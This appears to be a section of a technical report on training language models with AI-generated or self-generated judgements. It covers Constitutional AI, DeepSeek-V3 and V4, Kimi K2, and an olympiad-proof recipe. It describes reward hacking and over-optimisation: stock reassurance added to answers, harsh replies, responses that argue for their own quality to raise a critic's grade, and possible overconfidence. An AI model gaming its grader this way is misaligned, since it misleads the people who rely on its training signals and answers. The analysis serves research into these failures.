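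In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harm. They began with an assistant trained with human feedback only to be helpful. It answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, and this second model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts.

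A separate language model judged the pairs. Its prompt contained the conversation, one of 16 principles chosen at random, and the two responses as options A and B. The researchers used the probabilities it gave to A and B as soft labels. They trained a preference model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then trained the second model by reinforcement learning on the preference model's scores.

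The policy therefore did not score its own responses, and the judge did not change as the policy trained. Bai and colleagues had the policy's starting model write the pairs so that the preference model would be trained on responses similar to those it would score, at least early in the policy's training. They suggested collecting new AI labels as the policy changed, an approach that had helped with human labels, but left this to future work.

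#### Soft and clamped labels

Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so an option it rated at 80% was the better one about 80% of the time. Soft labels also avoid the unlimited reward gaps that hard labels imply under exact optimisation.

The researchers also tried letting the judge reason in writing before it chose. This made larger judges more accurate, but the judge usually named the better option at the end of its reasoning, so its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% helped more.

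The Bradley–Terry formula shows how tight the second clamp is. A preference model that fits a label p exactly gives the two responses a reward gap of log(p/(1−p)). The last column shows how much the exact optimum would then change the odds between them for an illustrative β = 0.1.

| Label | Reward gap | Factor by which the odds change |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | About 10²⁰ |
| 80% | 1.4 | About 1 million |
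| 60% | 0.4 | About 58 |

The clamp discards information, because a flagrantly harmful response and a slightly careless one both lose by 60% to 40%. It also limits the gap only between responses that the judge compared, so the preference model could still give a much higher score to a kind of response missing from its data.

#### Harsh and formulaic replies

Too much reinforcement learning made the replies worse. Over-trained models were too harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. When a user asked whether white people were superior to other races, one model correctly rejected the idea, then added "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

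Bai and colleagues call this an instance of Goodhart's law. It is an early sign of over-optimisation against labels from a language model, but they give only examples and do not measure how far quality fell. Their harmfulness score, which came from a model trained on crowdworkers' ratings, improved as training went on. It would probably not reflect this fault, since a reassuring stock phrase is not harmful.

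Their remedies included rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive answers, and using many principles instead of one. Both seemed to help, though again they judged the effect only qualitatively. The first remedy also relied on people to read the replies, notice the fault and change the judge's instructions, and a closed self-labelling loop has no such human review.

In the final comparison, crowdworkers rated the models trained on AI labels as more harmless than those trained on human labels for harm. This does not show that the AI labels were more accurate, because the two groups of models started from different checkpoints. The instructions to crowdworkers had also changed. They tended to reward evasive refusals when the human labels were collected, but in the final comparison they told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained their objections.

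### Voting in DeepSeek-V3

Two years later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the model it was training as one of the judges. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 671-billion-parameter model that judged answers to open-ended questions against written principles. DeepSeek took a vote over several of the model's judgements and used the result as feedback.

With six votes, the model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 87.0% to 89.6%. It improved by 4.9 points on reasoning and 2.8 points on difficult chat, but did not change on ordinary chat. Voting, like averaging repeated grades, does not correct mistakes the judge makes consistently.

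Self-judgement was only one source of reward. Programs checked mathematics and code where possible. DeepSeek also trained a reward model from V3's fine-tuned checkpoints. This model compared free-form answers with a known correct answer and scored creative writing without one. To make reward hacking less likely, DeepSeek included the reasoning behind each score in the reward model's training data. DeepSeek does not explain how it split open-ended questions between voting and the reward model, or whether the voting model changed during training.

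The training objective includes a KL penalty towards a reference model, but DeepSeek gives neither the penalty's weight, β, nor any schedule for updating the reference. Without β, we can't tell whether the penalty had any practical effect. In the majority-vote experiments, the usual values of β were hundreds of times too small to stop the model's answers from becoming unanimous.

DeepSeek reports that self-feedback greatly improved V3's performance in subjective evaluations, but gives no figures for a version trained without it. V3 reached a length-controlled win rate of 70.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 50.5% for its predecessor, V2.5. But V3 was also much larger and had different pretraining and fine-tuning data, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of self-feedback alone.

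DeepSeek separately tested another ingredient, training on responses derived from its reasoning model R1. On V2.5, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.6% to 83.2% and average response length from 769 to 1,510. In the self-labelled loops described earlier, growing length was often a sign of bias in the judge. Here it came from the R1-derived training data, and accuracy rose too, so longer answers from a production model do not by themselves indicate over-optimisation.

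### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, comes closer to the loop studied in this report. According to the announcement, the model acts as its own critic on tasks with no checkable answer, such as writing a research report.

K2 writes several responses to a prompt and compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics describe general qualities, such as clarity and a natural conversational style. People wrote others for particular kinds of task. A third group is meant to block exploits. One of these rules forbids opening with praise for the user or the question, and another forbids any sentence that explains why the response is good. Without the second rule, K2 could raise a response's grade by including an argument that the response is good.

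Moonshot warns that the rubrics may also favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous, because they penalise disclaimers and reward a single clear recommendation. K2 may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty, though Moonshot does not measure this effect.

#### Updating the critic on checkable tasks

K2 first learned to judge from public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic with K2's latest responses to tasks with verifiable results, which gave the critic reliable labels on the current policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues found that such labels reduced over-optimisation from round to round, but their gold model labelled the same kind of task that the policy was training on. Moonshot's labels cover mathematics, code and similar work, while the critic's unaided judgement matters most for writing and advice.

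The method assumes that better judgement carries over from tasks like mathematics to tasks like essay writing. A critic that has seen many confident but wrong solutions to mathematics problems might become more sceptical of confident essays. But it might instead learn to check arithmetic and still judge prose as it did before. Testing this would require a second critic without the updates from tasks like mathematics, and people to compare how well the two critics rank essays.

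#### Restraints on the policy

For each prompt, Moonshot samples a group of responses from the previous policy, π_old, and minimises the average of

(r − r̄ − τ log(π/π_old))²,

where r is a response's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and τ sets the strength of the restraint. The square is zero when log(π/π_old) equals (r − r̄)/τ. Apart from the normalising constant, this is the optimum of a KL-penalised objective with β = τ and the latest policy as the reference. As with any moving reference, small steps could add up without limit.

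Two other parts of the training may limit how far K2 drifts. An extra loss term trains K2 on a fixed set of hand-selected examples, much like mixing original data into a self-training loop. Moonshot also sets a token budget for each type of task, and cuts off and penalises any response that exceeds it. This directly limits the growth in length that appeared in many self-rewarding experiments. Moonshot gives neither the value of τ nor the weight on the fixed examples, so we can't use the formulas to estimate how far K2 could drift.

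### Joint training in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) relies more on self-judgement than either of these systems. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy's own network grades the responses using rubrics, and DeepSeek no longer trains a separate reward model to output a numerical score. Reinforcement learning improves the network's grading and writing together. People supply only a small, varied set of annotations.

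DeepSeek says the resulting scores are highly robust because the model can apply its reasoning ability to grading. That is plausible for answers whose faults can be found by careful reasoning, but less so for matters of taste. In its account of the method, DeepSeek does not compare these scores with those of a conventional reward model or describe the reward used to train the grading. A rising score is also hard to interpret because the policy and judge change together.

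The model that DeepSeek released is also one step removed from this process. DeepSeek first trained specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, using reinforcement learning. It then trained a single student to imitate more than ten of them on the student's own responses, by minimising

Σ w_i KL(π‖π_i),

where π_i is a specialist and w_i is its weight. This stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for the previous version, V3.2.

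The KL divergence here pulls the student towards the specialists, including any errors they learned from judging themselves, rather than holding it near its starting model. If the weights sum to one and are the same for every prompt, the student's optimal distribution is proportional to the product of the specialists' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. A bias in only one specialist, with a weight of 0.1, would then shrink to a tenth of its size in log-probability, but a bias common to all of them would reach the student in full. DeepSeek intends the student to follow whichever specialist suits the task. If it does, even one specialist's bias could survive within its field.

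Response length is no easier to interpret in V4 than in V3. DeepSeek trained V4's three reasoning modes with different length penalties and context windows, so an answer's length partly reflects these deliberate settings.

### A recipe without the self-analysis reward

At least one recent recipe gives self-judgement a smaller role. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes training Nemotron-3-Ultra to write proofs for olympiad problems. The recipe follows most of the reward design of DeepSeekMath-V2, an earlier system for mathematical proofs, but gives zero weight to the reward for self-analysis.

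Models from other developers did some of the judging. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale graded Nemotron's four attempts at each candidate problem, and the researchers kept the 9,597 problems that Nemotron solved between one and three times. GPT-5.5 then graded the model's progress on 133 separate problems from olympiads and other competitions. Both the training reward and the GPT-5.5 grades rose rapidly.

The GPT-5.5 grades are an outside check for over-optimisation, though GPT-5.5 may share some errors with whatever produced the training reward. The result shows that a model can improve quickly at proofs without a reward for self-analysis, but showing that that reward was harmful would take a matched run that kept it.

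### Why the effect of self-labelling is hard to isolate

The four systems that use AI judgement on open-ended tasks all combine it with signals from outside.

| System | Judge for open-ended tasks | Outside signals | Judge updated during training? | Disclosed restraint on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Separate language model, through a preference model | Written principles, human helpfulness labels | No | Reinforcement-learning settings from earlier work |
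| DeepSeek-V3 | Votes by V3, and a reward model trained from its checkpoints | Written principles, checkable answers | Not stated | KL penalty with unstated β |
| Kimi K2 | K2 itself | Rubrics, preference data, checkable answers | Yes, on checkable tasks | Penalty towards the previous policy, fixed examples, token budgets |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy's own network | Rubrics, a few human annotations, checkable answers | Yes, jointly with the policy | Length penalties for specialists, then KL towards the specialists |

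The outside labels often cover different questions from those the AI judges. In Constitutional AI, people supplied 43% of the preference labels but none of the labels for harm. In Kimi K2, programs check mathematics and code, while the model ranks its own essays. A high mathematics score shows that the checked part of the training worked and that the model as a whole did not collapse, but it is little evidence that the essays improved as much as the model's own grades suggest.

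The same gap limits how far the theorems on mixing in original data apply. Hand-selected solutions to coding problems would guarantee nothing about answers to personal questions. They might improve those answers through the shared weights, but the theorems do not cover that effect.

To measure what self-labelling contributes, a developer would need to compare two runs that use the same starting model, prompts and amount of training and differ only in the judge for the open-ended tasks. Smaller studies have done this. It would be expensive for a production model, but a developer could run a cheaper test on an older model, as DeepSeek did when it tested R1 data on V2.5. Outsiders would have learned more from a similar test of self-feedback than they can from V3's final benchmark scores.

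Developers also mostly describe models that were good enough to release. If a self-judging run went wrong, they could return to an earlier checkpoint, rewrite a rubric or reduce the weight on the model's own grades, and then publish only the corrected recipe. K2's rules against flattery and self-justification may have come from such corrections, though Moonshot does not report how often the model did either. The lack of published collapses is therefore weak evidence that collapses are rare. The clamps, rubrics, token budgets and checkable tasks are somewhat better evidence that developers do not expect a model's own judgement to be enough.
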